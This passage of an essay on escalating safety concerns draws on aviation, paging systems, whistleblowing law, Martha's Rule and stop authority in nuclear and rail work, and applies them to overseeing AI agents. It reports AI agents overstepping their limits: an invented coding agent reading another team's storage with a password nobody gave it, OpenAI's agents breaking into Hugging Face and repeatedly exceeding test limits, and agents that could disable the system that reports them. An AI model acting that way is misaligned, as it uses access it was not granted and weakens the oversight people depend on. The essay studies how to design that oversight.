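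One of its tools is a graded challenge, in which a pilot becomes more direct each time the previous attempt fails. Robert Besco, a retired airline captain, set out a version in the 1990s with four steps: probe, alert, challenge and emergency. On Flight 173, the engineer might have begun by asking how much fuel the captain wanted to have left on landing. If that failed, he could have alerted the captain that the tanks would be empty in twenty minutes, and then challenged the plan itself: "We need to turn for the airport now, whatever the gear is doing." The last step is an emergency warning, and if the captain ignores that too, another pilot takes over. These steps let a junior person begin politely, as most will anyway, but stop them from repeating the same polite hint when it isn't working.

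Under the two-challenge rule, if the pilot at the controls doesn't respond to two challenges, the other pilot may assume that something is wrong with him and take control. The rule grew partly out of concern about pilots who fall ill without anyone noticing. Harper, Kidera and Cullen (1971) had captains in a United simulator quietly stop flying properly during the final approach. About a quarter of those flights hit the ground because the first officer did not take over in time. The rule helps because the first officer can act after two unanswered challenges, without the delicate judgement of whether a superior is incompetent or having a stroke.

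Read literally, though, the two-challenge rule would not have saved either aircraft. It is meant for a superior who doesn't respond, and it does much less about one who hears the warning and carries on. Both captains had responded to their crews. The KLM captain confidently gave a wrong answer to the question about Pan Am, and the United captain discussed fuel several times. A clearer challenge would probably have helped more in both cockpits, because neither captain had heard anyone say outright that he was about to crash.

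It also depends on a second set of controls and a second person qualified to use them. An engineer at an AI company may have neither, and a colleague who is slow to reply at night is more likely to be asleep than incapacitated. The engineer can still borrow the idea of a fixed limit on unanswered messages. If she and the safety lead agree beforehand that she may go to someone else after the second one, she need not worry about whether she is making a fuss.

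### Whether the training works

In *A Review of Flightcrew-Involved, Major Accidents of U.S. Air Carriers* (1994), the NTSB examined 37 accidents from 1978 to 1990 in which the crew's actions played a part. In 31 of them, a crew member failed to monitor what another was doing or to challenge a mistake. Captains and first officers usually share the flying about equally, but the captain was flying in more than 80% of these accidents, so the person who needed to object was usually the junior one.

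The 84% combines failures to notice an error with failures to challenge it. A first officer who never noticed the altimeter was not being deferential, and being more assertive would not have helped him. The study also covered only flights that crashed. Crews may fail to challenge small errors on many safe flights, and a challenge that prevented a crash would have kept that flight out of the sample. The study gives airlines strong reason to pay attention to monitoring and challenging, but it doesn't show how many accidents better training would prevent.

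Evaluations of CRM training give fairly good evidence that it changes what crews do, at least in the short run. In *Team Training in the Skies*, Salas, Burke and colleagues (2001) reviewed 58 published accounts and found that trainees generally liked the courses, learned from them and often behaved differently afterwards, in simulators or on real flights. In a meta-analysis of 16 evaluations, O'Connor, Campbell and colleagues (2008) found large effects on attitudes and behaviour and a medium effect on knowledge. Neither group could establish an effect on accidents, because crashes are so rare that an airline could train all its pilots and wait decades for a measurable difference.

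In *Pilot Error in Air Carrier Mishaps*, Baker, Qiang and colleagues (2008) studied 558 mishaps at American airlines between 1983 and 2002. The rate of mishaps involving poor crew interaction fell by 68%, from 2.8 to 0.9 per 10 million flights. Crew resource management (CRM) training is meant to prevent such mishaps, and airlines were adopting it over those years. But they were also buying better simulators and cockpit warning systems, and there were no untrained airlines for comparison, so nobody can say how much of the fall was due to CRM.

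Crews who have had the training also stay silent at times. In *Silence That May Kill*, Bienefeld and Grote (2012) surveyed 1,751 crew members at a European airline and found that they had spoken up in only about half of the situations where they thought they should. A short course doesn't necessarily work in other fields either. Raemer, Kolbe and colleagues (2016) randomly assigned 71 practising anaesthetists to attend a workshop on speaking up either before or after a simulated operation. Those who had already attended challenged their colleagues no more than the others did. An afternoon seminar for AI engineers would reproduce very little of airline training, which crews repeat throughout their careers while working under captains who have taken the same course.

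### Robinson's case that culture matters more than rules

Airlines come up often in the debate about OpenAI, most recently because of David Robinson, who led the writing of the company's safety reports. He resigned in October 2026 and published an essay in The Atlantic called *I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken*. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*, he had worked there for three and a half years, helped draft its Preparedness Framework and overseen the safety reports for 12 launches. He therefore knows the company's rules unusually well, and he does not think they are the main problem. "We need to talk about culture," he wrote, as quoted by Financial Express.

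He mainly criticizes what OpenAI calls iterative deployment, releasing a system and strengthening its safeguards as problems appear. He thinks this approach comes from confident people who have always managed to fix things afterwards, and that it becomes more dangerous as systems become more capable. He described incidents like the attack on Hugging Face as typical of an industry that works so quickly and flexibly. He wants developers to operate more like nuclear plants or busy airports, with enough redundancy and slow planning that one person's mistake cannot cause a disaster. He also wants new science to ensure that models make safe choices when nobody is watching, and he wants it before companies build much more capable systems.

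OpenAI replied that it keeps its models from becoming more capable than it can safely manage, and that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to slow down. Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’* also reports that the company is working with more external evaluators and improving its real-time monitoring, to catch bad behaviour earlier in training. The pauses count in its favour because they are expensive and outsiders can see some of them. But Robinson's complaint is about how people at OpenAI think and how fast they work, which a list of safeguards doesn't address.

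His own departure illustrates why raising concerns can seem futile. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* reports that he felt he should have stayed and fought for a fundamental change in thinking, but found this next to impossible at the speed the company was moving. If the person in charge of its safety reports thought so, a new engineer could hardly expect to do better. This is one man's account, and people who resign in protest tend to be less happy with their employer than those who stay. The OpenAI employees who wanted to warn the police about the Tumbler Ridge user did speak up, but management rejected their case.

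Aviation supports Robinson's argument less strongly than he suggests. Its culture changed largely because people wrote rules. The NTSB recommended the training, American regulators made it compulsory for airline crews in the 1990s, and airlines put the two-challenge rule in their manuals. A first officer can cite the manual to a captain who resents being corrected. A regulator can also check whether an airline has held its courses more easily than it can check a company's claim that its culture has improved. Robinson is right that a rule does little if people are too rushed or too discouraged to use it. But a company that wants a different culture still has to decide what its staff should do differently, and it will probably have to write that down.

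### Rewriting a vague message

Plain wording is one thing an organisation can teach without waiting for its culture to improve. Suppose that the engineer in the invented case, having seen the coding agent use a stray password, had sent the safety lead this:

> Hi, sorry to bother you so late. The coding agent seems to be doing something slightly odd with credentials. It's probably nothing, but it might be worth a look when you have a minute?

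A tired person could read this on his phone and reasonably go back to sleep. She has told him that it is probably nothing and that it can wait, and she believes neither. A better version would be:

> Since 21:40, the coding agent has been reading another team's storage with a password nobody gave it. The log is attached, with the relevant lines highlighted. The agent is still running and has access. I don't know whether it has copied or changed anything. Please suspend it and cancel the password. I need your decision by 22:00, because the job is due to run all night. If I haven't heard from you by then, I will phone your deputy.

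The first sentence states the hazard, so he will see it even if he reads nothing else. The time and the log are evidence he can check. By saying what she doesn't know, she avoids exaggerating, and he is more likely to believe the rest. She asks for two specific actions, so he can approve one and refuse the other.

An effective message is direct without being an order. Fischer and Orasanu, psychologists who studied how pilots correct one another, found around 2000 that captains tended to favour commands and first officers hints. Both ranks thought a request worked best when it was neither too blunt nor too soft, appealed to the crew's shared responsibility and came with a reason.

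Wording a concern well doesn't make it safe to send. The News International's *Study reveals AI can silence employees, not just help them* (2026) describes an employee who has a chatbot smooth out a message challenging a bad decision, and points out that this doesn't remove the risks of dissent. Organisational psychologists define employee voice as the readiness to speak when silence would be safer, which a chatbot cannot supply. If the employee asks for a more polite message, the chatbot may well add apologies.

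The deadline is probably the hardest part to write, because a junior engineer may feel she has no right to set one for a safety lead. Giving the reason for the deadline helps. So does a standard form that requires every sender to say when they need an answer, because then nobody looks presumptuous for setting a deadline.

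## When the responsible person does not respond: deadlines and automatic handover

The engineer's better message ended with a promise to phone the deputy at 22:00. The call still depends on her, and she might lose her nerve or fall asleep first. Companies that run online services solved a version of this problem long ago, because a payment system that fails at 3 am loses money even if everyone is asleep. They use paging software, which alerts the engineer on duty and, if that engineer doesn't answer, alerts somebody else.

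### How an alert moves on by itself

When a monitoring program detects a fault, the paging software rings the on-call engineer's phone. If she doesn't press a button to acknowledge the alert before the timeout, the software rings a second engineer, and then perhaps a manager. The alert is passed on without anyone having to accuse the first engineer of anything. Google's handbook *Site Reliability Engineering* (Beyer, Jones and colleagues, 2016) gives typical response times of five minutes for services that the public uses directly and thirty minutes for less urgent ones.

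Someone can acknowledge an alert half asleep and then do nothing more. Products such as PagerDuty therefore let a team set a second timer, which reopens an acknowledged alert if nobody resolves it in time. A safety concern also needs two timers, one for acknowledging it and one for deciding what to do. The first can be short, because confirming receipt takes seconds. The second should depend on how fast the harm could grow. A decision on a misbehaving agent might be due within minutes, while a doubt about a benchmark score could wait a week. An automatic reply should stop neither timer, because it doesn't show that anyone has read the concern.

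The next recipient needs at least the same powers as the first. If the safety lead can suspend the coding agent but his deputy can't, the deputy will have to phone around after the 22:00 handover to find someone who can.

Paging software usually has no default action for when nobody responds. It can start again from the top of its contact list, but the fault remains. Many trains, however, have a device that regularly prompts the driver to press a pedal or button, and applies the brakes if he doesn't respond within seconds. Braking is a good default because a stopped train is nearly always safer than a moving one with an unconscious driver, and a driver who was merely distracted can set off again.

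A default can also favour going ahead. In the United States, a company may start testing a new drug on people 30 days after the Food and Drug Administration receives its application, unless the agency objects. But it can't sell the drug until the agency approves it, however long that takes. The difference is reasonable, because a trial exposes fewer people to the drug, under closer supervision. Defaults also affect who benefits from staying silent. If a launch goes ahead unless someone decides otherwise, a manager who wants it has a reason not to respond to safety concerns.

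Suspension is a reasonable default for a coding agent working overnight, because only a few hours of work are lost. It would be a poor default for an agent defending a hospital's network during an attack. That agent might instead lose one permission, such as access to patient records, and keep running with the rest. Somebody has to choose the default for each system in advance, because it takes effect only when nobody is available to decide.

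### What people do when nobody has fixed the next step

Without a paging tool or a rule, a person whose concern goes unanswered has to choose the next recipient herself. In *Whistleblowing as a Protracted Process*, Vandekerckhove and Phillips (2019) studied how people do this in 868 cases from a British advice line for whistleblowers. People generally raised a concern inside the organisation two or more times before taking it outside, if they ever did. At each attempt they tended to look for someone more independent, so a person who began with her line manager might go next to senior management or a specialist channel, and only later to a regulator.

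*Whistleblowing: The Inside Story* (2013), an earlier report on 1,000 cases from the same advice line, found that 83% of people had raised their concern at most twice, and that 60% had received no response from management, good or bad.

These figures come from people who sought advice, often because something had gone wrong. They leave out people whose manager fixed the problem quickly and people who gave up after one attempt and told nobody else. Some callers will also have tried again after the call. The 60% is therefore not an estimate of how often British managers ignore concerns. The pattern of attempts is more useful because, if most people stop after two, a third recipient who depends on the reporter's persistence will seldom hear of the concern, even if that recipient is the first one independent enough to act.

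### Lawyers and auditors

American law specifies what two professions that are well placed to see corporate wrongdoing early must do when a company doesn't act on their reports. For lawyers, the requirement comes from the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, passed after the collapse of Enron, an energy company that had hidden its debts. The Act told the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets, to make lawyers report evidence of serious violations to a company's chief lawyer or chief executive. If that person "does not appropriately respond to the evidence", in the Act's words, the lawyer must go to the board or to a committee of its independent directors.

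Part 205 (SEC, 2012) requires a lawyer who finds credible evidence of a material violation to report it "forthwith" to the chief legal officer, or to both that officer and the chief executive. The chief legal officer must look into it and, if he concludes that there was no violation, must tell the lawyer why. Unless the lawyer reasonably believes that she has received an appropriate response within a reasonable time, she must take the evidence to the board's audit committee. She may go there directly if reporting to the executives would be futile. If the directors don't respond appropriately either, she must explain to them and to the executives why she thinks the response was inappropriate. She may also disclose confidential information to the SEC, without the company's consent, to prevent a violation likely to cause investors substantial injury.

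Part 205 is a useful model because it defines an appropriate response. The reporting lawyer must reasonably believe that no violation has occurred, that the company has taken suitable steps to stop or remedy any violation, or that the company, with the board's consent, has had a lawyer review the evidence. In the last case, the company must also have largely carried out the reviewer's recommendations or been advised by the reviewer that it has a plausible legal defence. This makes it harder to close a concern with only a promise to look into it. A developer could write a similar definition for concerns about its agents. The safety lead would have to show that the engineer had misread the log, suspend the agent, or name an independent reviewer and a date.

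But the rule doesn't say how long a "reasonable time" is, and as of May 2025 the SEC had not put a number on that step. A lawyer who depends on the company for her salary or fees has to decide for herself when her boss's response is overdue. A junior lawyer meets her duty by telling her supervisor. If the supervisor does nothing, she may take the matter further but doesn't have to. The rule also lets a company set up a compliance committee with independent directors. A lawyer who reports to that committee has no duty to assess its answer. This is easier for her, but it removes the person most likely to notice that the committee hasn't answered.

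Section 10A of the Securities Exchange Act, which Congress added in 1995, sets a deadline for escalating an auditor's concerns. When an accounting firm checking a company's books finds signs of an illegal act, it must inform management as soon as practicable and make sure that the audit committee knows, unless the matter is clearly trivial. If the company doesn't correct the problem, the firm reports its conclusions directly to the board. The board then has one business day to notify the SEC and must send the auditor a copy of the notice.

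Suppose the auditor's report reaches the board on a Monday. If the auditor has not received a copy of the notice by the end of Tuesday, it must either resign or send its report to the SEC by the end of Wednesday. An auditor that resigns must still send the report by the same deadline. The missing copy is enough to require this, so the auditor doesn't have to find out what the directors discussed or intended. The law also protects the auditor from private lawsuits over what the report says, and the SEC can seek a penalty if the auditor wilfully fails to send it.

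This part of the path is quick, but reaching it can take a long time. The SEC lists three conditions for a report to the board. The illegal act must be material to the company's accounts. Senior management and the board must have failed to take timely and appropriate action. That failure must be serious enough that the auditor would expect to modify its audit report or resign. The auditor has no deadline for reaching these conclusions, and an auditor who wants to keep a client may be slow to do so.

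The SEC receives fewer than ten of these reports a year (SEC, 2025). The threat of a report may lead companies to fix the problem first, or auditors may avoid making the findings that would trigger the deadline. The count is compatible with either explanation, and outsiders can't easily see the cases that companies resolved beforehand. Developers could easily copy the one-day deadline, but it would achieve little if an evaluator could take months to decide whether to trigger it.

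### Martha's Rule

Martha Mills was 13 when she died in 2021. She had injured her pancreas falling off her bicycle, and in a London hospital she developed sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Her parents repeatedly told staff that she was getting worse. A coroner ruled in 2022 that she would probably have survived if the hospital had moved her to intensive care earlier. Her parents then campaigned for the scheme named after her.

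Under Martha's Rule, staff ask patients at least once a day whether they feel better or worse. If patients, relatives or staff think that someone is deteriorating and that the treating team isn't responding, they can call for an urgent review by a different clinical team without the treating team's permission. The caller is entitled to an assessment by someone who has not already formed a view of the case, but not to a particular treatment. The caller decides how long to wait before asking for a review, so there is no formal timeout.

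Penningtons Manches Cooper's *Martha’s Rule Expands Into Maternity Services And A&E* (2026) gives the most recent national figures, which cover September 2024 to July 2026. Hospitals recorded 19,177 calls, 72% of them from families and carers. Of these calls, 5,660 concerned acute deterioration, a rapid worsening of the patient's condition. The reviews led to 749 transfers to intensive, enhanced or specialist care and 2,683 other changes in treatment, so about 18% of all calls led to one or the other.

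Many of the remaining calls also raised real problems. In the first 18 months, 2,951 calls led staff to address other clinical concerns, such as late medication or tests, and 3,054 helped with communication or discharge planning, according to NHS England's *1,000 NHS staff call Martha’s Rule helplines in first 18 months* (2026). Hospital staff made 1,781 calls in that period because they needed another route, even though they already had colleagues and managers to turn to. As Martha's parents pointed out, these staff calls are evidence that hierarchy and some doctors' dislike of being challenged affect care every day.

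The figures do not show how many lives the rule has saved. Without it, a patient whom the review team sent to intensive care at 4 pm might have died on the ward, or her own doctors might have sent her at 5 pm. Estimating the number of lives saved would require a comparison with similar hospitals or wards without the scheme. NHS England's *Martha's Rule Programme July 2025* (2025) also states that hospitals submit the data voluntarily and that the totals count calls, so one patient can appear several times. In those first eleven months, 54% of the calls about acute deterioration ended in documented advice with no change to the patient's care. These calls were not necessarily mistakes, since a second team may have confirmed that the treatment was right.

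An interim evaluation at three hospitals found that patients, families and staff felt the rule gave them more of a voice. It also found that hospitals needed to do more to tell callers what their calls had led to, and that isolated patients, people with cognitive impairments and those who struggled with English could find the rule hard to use. In a survey for the evaluation, 32% of the public had heard of the rule, and people with more education were four times as likely to know about it. A path that relies on someone to make a call will miss patients who have nobody to make it. An evaluation of patients' outcomes is still to come. Meanwhile, the NHS is extending the rule to every accident and emergency department by March 2028, after a trial in seven hospital trusts that produced 69 calls.

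### How much a second or third recipient helps

Suppose, for illustration, that each of three recipients has a 30% chance of failing to act on a concern, because they are asleep or ill, or have a flat battery. If these failures are independent, the chance that all three fail is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 2.7%.

But they are seldom independent. All three may use a chat service that is down. They may be on the same flight to a conference, or work for the same executive, who has told them that the launch can't be delayed. Engineers who assess the safety of nuclear plants call these common-cause failures. In a simple version of their method, they assume that a fixed share of each component's failures comes from a cause that disables all the components.

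Let that share be a fifth. The shared cause then occurs with probability 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06. In the other 94% of cases, each recipient must still fail often enough to bring his own total to 0.3, which works out at 0.24 ÷ 0.94, or about 0.255. The probability that nobody acts is therefore

0.06 + 0.94 × 0.255³ ≈ 0.076,

or 7.6%, almost three times the first answer. The table repeats the calculation for shorter and longer lists, with an equally illustrative timeout of 15 minutes for each person.

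| Recipients | Nobody acts, if failures are independent | Nobody acts, if a fifth of failures are shared | Time until the default action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% | 15 minutes |
| 2 | 9% | 12.1% | 30 minutes |
| 3 | 2.7% | 7.6% | 45 minutes |
| 4 | 0.8% | 6.4% | 60 minutes |

A fourth recipient adds another quarter of an hour and helps very little, and no number of extra recipients could bring the share of missed concerns below 6%. Making the three recipients less alike would work better. If shared causes made up only a tenth of each person's failures, three recipients would miss 5.1% of concerns, fewer than four do in the table. A company could choose a deputy in another time zone, call him as well as message him, and make sure that one of the three doesn't answer to the person who wants the launch. It should also keep the paging system off any network its agents can reach, because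 agents like those that caused the outage at OpenAI could otherwise disable the system that reports them.

With three recipients, the coding agent that the engineer noticed at 21:40 would keep running until the default suspended it at 22:25. That would be quick enough for some incidents. OpenAI's agents did much of the damage at Hugging Face within 13 hours, so a 45-minute escalation that started near the beginning would have left time to prevent most of it. But an agent that acts every two seconds can take 1,350 actions in 45 minutes, and it may need only one of them to copy a password.

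Shortening the timeout to five minutes per person would bring the default forward to 21:55, but more people would miss the call because they were in the shower or driving. If each person's chance of failing to respond rose from 0.3 to 0.5, 12.5% of concerns would go unanswered even if the failures were independent. When harm can happen faster than people can reply, it makes more sense to apply the default first. The agent loses the disputed permission as soon as the alert goes out, and the people on the list decide whether to restore it. A slow reply then leaves the agent idle for longer. This approach requires a person or program with the authority to interrupt the agent without asking first.

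### Too many alerts

An automatic handover works well only if alerts are fairly rare. Martha's Rule helplines took 1,678 calls in July 2026, their busiest month, according to LBC's *Martha’s Rule to be extended to every hospital A&E department in England*. The scheme covers 221 inpatient sites, according to NHS England's *NHS to expand ‘life-saving’ Martha’s Rule to all A&Es* (2026). Each site therefore averaged about one call every four days, which is few enough for a clinical team to take every call seriously.

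The mix of calls has changed as the scheme has grown. In the first eleven months, 41% of calls concerned acute deterioration, but the later totals imply that the share fell to about a quarter over the following year. By then more hospitals had joined and more people knew about the helplines, so the drop needn't mean that callers had become careless. But a team that expects most calls to be about something other than acute deterioration could become slower to answer.

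Software can raise alarms in far greater numbers. Suppose a developer's agents carry out 100,000 tasks a day, one of them dangerous, and its monitor catches the dangerous one but wrongly flags one in every thousand of the others. Even this excellent monitor produces about 100 false alarms for each real one. At ten minutes an alert, reviewing them takes 17 hours. One person on an eight-hour shift can review 48, and the rest time out and pass to a deputy, who soon has a full queue too. Overload is one of the shared causes noted in the earlier calculation, and an escalation path can create it by passing every unanswered alert to the same few people. If the default is to suspend the agent, dozens of harmless tasks stop every day, and the staff who depend on them will ask to have the default switched off.

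*Alarm Fatigue* (Sendelbach and Funk, 2013) cites research in which between 72% and 99% of clinical alarms were false, and describes how hospital staff become desensitised to alarms. Google's handbook treats attention as limited and sets a maximum of two incidents per twelve-hour shift, because it estimates that each takes about six hours to deal with properly, including the follow-up.

Several remedies are fairly simple. Software can merge alerts that have the same cause, so that one faulty agent produces one call. Weak signals can go to a daytime queue with a timeout of a day or two, and teams can retire alert rules that have never led anyone to act. But a team could also filter out an alert that matters, like the one OpenAI's on-call staff received on 27 June 2026.

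A company can test the path to find out whether it has gone too far in either direction. It could insert realistic false concerns at random hours and count how many get a decision before the deadline, which would replace the invented 0.3 with a measured number. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends that outside evaluators examine whether a developer's staff properly escalate and review flags from its monitoring systems, and these drills would give the evaluators data for that.

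### When an AI agent is waiting for an answer

Sometimes the agent itself needs a decision and its human contact doesn't reply. Two developers have published norms for this. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, released in January 2026, tells Claude to look for ways around the delay, because waiting for a person can waste a lot of time on a long task. For example, Claude can put the question to a human while carrying on with other work, or make a choice that is easy to reverse. It should be much readier to stop and wait before a potentially destructive action. If it notices that a process is still running and no human seems to be aware of it, it may bring the work to an orderly close.

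Under the September 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec*, the instructions for an agent that works with some independence must include a "shutdown timer", a limit on time, cost or something similar after which it stops. The agent should then leave things tidy and not try to extend the limit unless someone has told it to. Stopping is the cautious default, and it doesn't depend on the agent noticing that anything is wrong.

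Both norms are sensible about reversible and irreversible steps, but neither provides a second recipient for a concern when the first does not respond. Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude may escalate a concern through a designated channel if someone with the authority to do so has set one up. Otherwise, for now, it should basically rule out reporting wrongdoing to outsiders on its own initiative. So an agent can't report outside the company, as a securities lawyer may when the board ignores her. This restriction is reasonable because an agent may misread a situation or be deceived, and thousands of copies could make the same mistake at once. But it means the company using the agent has to name the second recipient.

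A published norm also doesn't guarantee that a model will follow it. OpenAI's agents, for example, repeatedly went beyond the limits of their tests. A limit that the agent can't change is safer than an instruction to stop. Suppose a coding agent's password expires at 22:00 unless a person renews it. If nobody does, the agent loses access even if it has decided that its work is too important to interrupt.

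## Authority to stop without permission

The engineer in the invented case could have killed the coding agent's process, but no rule authorised her to. The rules in an American nuclear plant's control room would have required her to act. Reactor operators, pilots and railway workers have had some form of stop authority for decades. Their rules differ in what a person must believe before stopping, who may restart, and what protects someone whose concern turns out to be unfounded.

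### Reactors, aircraft and railway tracks

ANSI N18.7 (1976), an American standard for running nuclear plants, makes operators responsible for shutting down a reactor if they judge that its safety is in jeopardy. They must also shut it down if a reading passes the limit for automatic shutdown and the automatic system hasn't acted. Restarting takes longer because staff must first find out why the reactor stopped and establish that it can run safely. A senior operator then directs its return to power. A mistaken shutdown is expensive, since a 1,000-megawatt reactor selling electricity at $40 per megawatt-hour loses $960,000 in revenue a day.

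Sometimes a shutdown isn't enough, and the safest action would break the plant's licence. In the early 1980s the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) proposed letting plants take "reasonable action" outside their licence conditions in an emergency if the public needed immediate protection. The adopted rule, 10 CFR 50.54(x), applies only when no permitted action that would protect people equally well is immediately apparent. NRC's *When Licensees Depart From a License Condition or Technical Specification* explains that a licensed senior operator must approve the departure, so the shift doesn't have to wait for head office. The plant must then notify the NRC within an hour. Because the test is whether the action was reasonable, a plant should not be in breach merely because the emergency turned out milder than it looked.

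A pilot in command has broader powers. Under 14 CFR 91.3 (eCFR, *Responsibility and authority of the pilot in command*), the pilot is the final authority on the operation of the aircraft. In an emergency that requires immediate action, the pilot may break any flight rule in that part of the regulations, to the extent that the emergency demands. According to FAA's *Emergency Procedures* (2015), a pilot who leaves the cleared route or altitude as a result must tell the controller as soon as possible and obtain a new clearance. The new clearance is the nearest equivalent to permission to restart. The pilot has to send the regulator a written report only if it asks for one. The rule protects pilots who faced a real emergency, but tribunals have been less forgiving of pilots who caused their own. A first officer has no such authority, apart from what the two-challenge rule gives.

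On American railways, every track worker has a more limited right. The BMWE, a track workers' union, quotes the federal rule (49 CFR 214.311), which guarantees each employee "the absolute right to challenge in good faith" whether the protection against trains at a work site complies with the railway's own rules. The worker needs only an honest belief that it doesn't, even if he turns out to be wrong. He may stay clear of the track until the challenge is resolved, and the employer must have a written procedure for resolving challenges promptly and fairly. A related rule lets an employee refuse to operate a track machine he believes is unsafe, and the employer can't make him use it while the challenge is open (GPO, 2011).

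These rights mostly let workers withdraw only themselves, and the challenge over track protection covers only breaches of existing rules. A 2024 rule for urban rail systems, reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Good faith safety challenge*, is broader in both respects. Workers may refuse any assignment they believe is unsafe, but they must describe the concern. The whole work group must stay off the track until the concern is resolved.

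The railway gives a small power to everyone, while nuclear plants and airlines reserve larger powers for people with licences and long training. An AI developer could similarly let any engineer suspend a single agent, for example, but reserve the power to halt a whole training run for a trained duty officer. In either case, someone other than the person who stopped the work should review the evidence and decide when it resumes. The engineer could then act on a suspicion without proving it first.

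### Deepwater Horizon and Überlingen

The authority to stop work only helps if people recognise when to use it. Everyone on Deepwater Horizon, an oil rig in the Gulf of Mexico that BP had hired from Transocean, had the authority to stop unsafe work. On 20 April 2010, the crew tested whether the cement in a newly drilled well was holding back the oil and gas. After they released the pressure in the drill pipe, it should have stayed at zero, but it rose again, eventually to 1,400 pounds per square inch.

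*Deep Water* (2011), the national commission's report on the Deepwater Horizon disaster, recounts how the men on the rig discussed the pressure reading and accepted an explanation called the "bladder effect", which experts later dismissed. They repeated the test on a different pipe, saw no flow, and declared the well sealed, although the drill pipe still showed 1,400 psi. About two hours later the well blew out, and the explosions killed 11 people.

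Fear may have played some part. *Workers on Doomed Rig Voiced Concern About Safety* (Urbina, 2010) reported a survey from the weeks before the disaster, in which only about half of the workers interviewed felt they could report risky behaviour without reprisal. But the crew on duty had seen the reading and discussed it at length, and they seem to have carried on mainly because they had found a reason not to worry. A rule that work stops when a pressure reading is unexplained would have helped more than another reminder of their right to stop, because those who wanted to continue would have had to show that it was safe.

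Federal rules for offshore drilling have since required companies to give all personnel the authority to stop work without fear of reprisal. They also require each company to name one person on the rig with ultimate authority. Work may resume only when that person determines that the danger has passed, and the decision must be recorded in writing.

The collision over Überlingen, in southern Germany, happened because two authorities gave opposite orders. On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian airliner and a cargo plane were approaching each other at the same height. The air traffic controller in Zurich, who was working alone at two screens, noticed late and told the Russian crew to descend. Seconds later, the collision-avoidance system in their cockpit told them to climb. The same system in the cargo plane told its pilots to descend, and they did. The Russian crew obeyed the controller, who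 did not know about the automatic commands and repeated his instruction. The two aircraft collided as they descended, and all 71 people on board died.

German investigators reported in 2004 that the international rules on the system were incomplete and partly contradictory. Pilots now have a clear instruction to follow the automatic system, even if a controller tells them otherwise. The Russian crew needed to know beforehand which order took priority. A general preference for caution would not have helped them, because both orders were meant to prevent the collision.

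AI developers now have automatic monitors and human supervisors with power over the same agents, so developers need a similar ranking. For most research work, the rule can simply be that a stop from either a monitor or a supervisor holds until a named person lifts it. An agent that controls equipment or defends a network needs a more detailed rule, because stopping and continuing may both be dangerous.

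### When a stop is worth its cost

Someone with the authority to stop still has to decide how worried to be before using it. Let *p* be the probability of harm if the work continues, *L* the loss that stopping would avoid, and *C* the cost of stopping. Continuing costs *p* × *L* on average, so it makes sense to stop when

*p* × *L* > *C*, or equivalently *p* > *C* ÷ *L*.

Suppose a developer is training a model on 100,000 chips that cost $2 an hour each, so a ten-hour stop costs $2 million. If the harm would cost $500 million, the threshold is 2 ÷ 500, or 0.4%. An engineer who is 99% sure that nothing is wrong should stop the run, because the remaining 1% is more than twice the threshold. *L* is only the loss that a stop can still avoid, so if half the damage is already done, the threshold doubles to 0.8%.

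The rule can be applied roughly to OpenAI's decision of 27 June 2026 to let an evaluation continue, two weeks before its agents broke into Hugging Face. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports expert estimates that the computing power OpenAI used to investigate the attack cost between $4 million and $15 million. If stopping the evaluation in June would have cost $100,000, an invented but plausible figure, a 2.5% chance of a $4 million investigation would have justified stopping. This calculation leaves out the harm to Hugging Face and the cost of pausing training afterwards.

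Frequent false stops make the rule harder to accept. At the 0.4% threshold, 249 out of 250 stops are unnecessary, and all 250 together cost as much as the one disaster they prevent. If staff stop a run ten times a year at that level of risk, the company spends $20 million a year and prevents one disaster every 25 years on average. There is an 82% chance that all fifty stops in the first five years will be false. An executive reviewing the policy would then probably see $100 million spent with no visible benefit. Even a stop that prevents a disaster can look like a waste, because the disaster doesn't happen.

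An engineer who expects blame for a false stop, and no credit for a useful one, will wait until she is much more than 0.4% sure. Legal protection for honest mistakes brings her threshold closer to the company's. The company can also make the first stop cheaper by limiting it to a half-hour pause, which costs $100,000 in the same training run and lowers the threshold to 0.02%. Staff can use that half-hour to check the logs and extend the stop only if they find something. But even short stops carry a risk that doesn't appear in the accounts, because people who keep losing work may start to move it to machines that nobody monitors.

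The rule tends to undervalue stopping when the harm is irreversible. A developer that halts a run by mistake can restart it from the last saved copy of the model, but it can't take back a model that someone has stolen. Stopping gives the developer time to learn more while both choices remain open. The rule isn't much use, however, when the possible loss is enormous. If the loss would be $5 trillion, a stop that costs $2 million is worthwhile at a probability of one in 2.5 million. Nobody can tell whether a strange log entry makes a catastrophe that likely, and anyone who took the number literally might never let a run continue. For losses of that size, a written trigger such as unauthorised internet access is more useful than a probability estimate.

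Some systems are dangerous to shut down. A reactor keeps producing heat after the chain reaction stops. At Fukushima in 2011, the running reactors shut down correctly after the earthquake, but their cores melted because the tsunami had cut power to their cooling systems. At Chernobyl in 1986, the emergency shutdown helped set off the explosion because the control rods briefly increased the reaction as they entered the core. *C* should therefore include the expected harm from stopping. If the $2 million stop also had a 1% chance of causing a $300 million accident, its expected cost would be $5 million and the threshold would rise to 1%.

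Abruptly stopping an AI agent while it is moving a hospital's patient records to a new database could leave doctors without access to either copy. The agent's designers should decide beforehand what it can safely return to, such as the old database in read-only form. Otherwise, the person with the authority to stop it will have good reason to hesitate.

### Human oversight in the EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has a similar requirement for high-risk AI systems, which include those used for recruitment, credit scoring and emergency triage, as well as AI in some regulated products. Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to override a system's output and to halt the system "in a safe state" with a "stop" button or similar procedure. In principle, the safe-state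 requirement addresses the hospital database problem.

Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. If a deployer has reason to consider that the system may present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights even when used as instructed, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities without undue delay. It must also report any serious incident immediately. "Reason to consider" is a fairly low standard, closer to the railway worker's good-faith standard than to proof of harm.

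These duties would be a real improvement for the nurse who distrusts an emergency triage tool, because her hospital would have to make sure somebody could switch it off. But the duty to suspend falls on the hospital, which could still require her to ask a manager first. Neither article specifies who may turn the tool back on, or what protects an overseer who stopped it by mistake.

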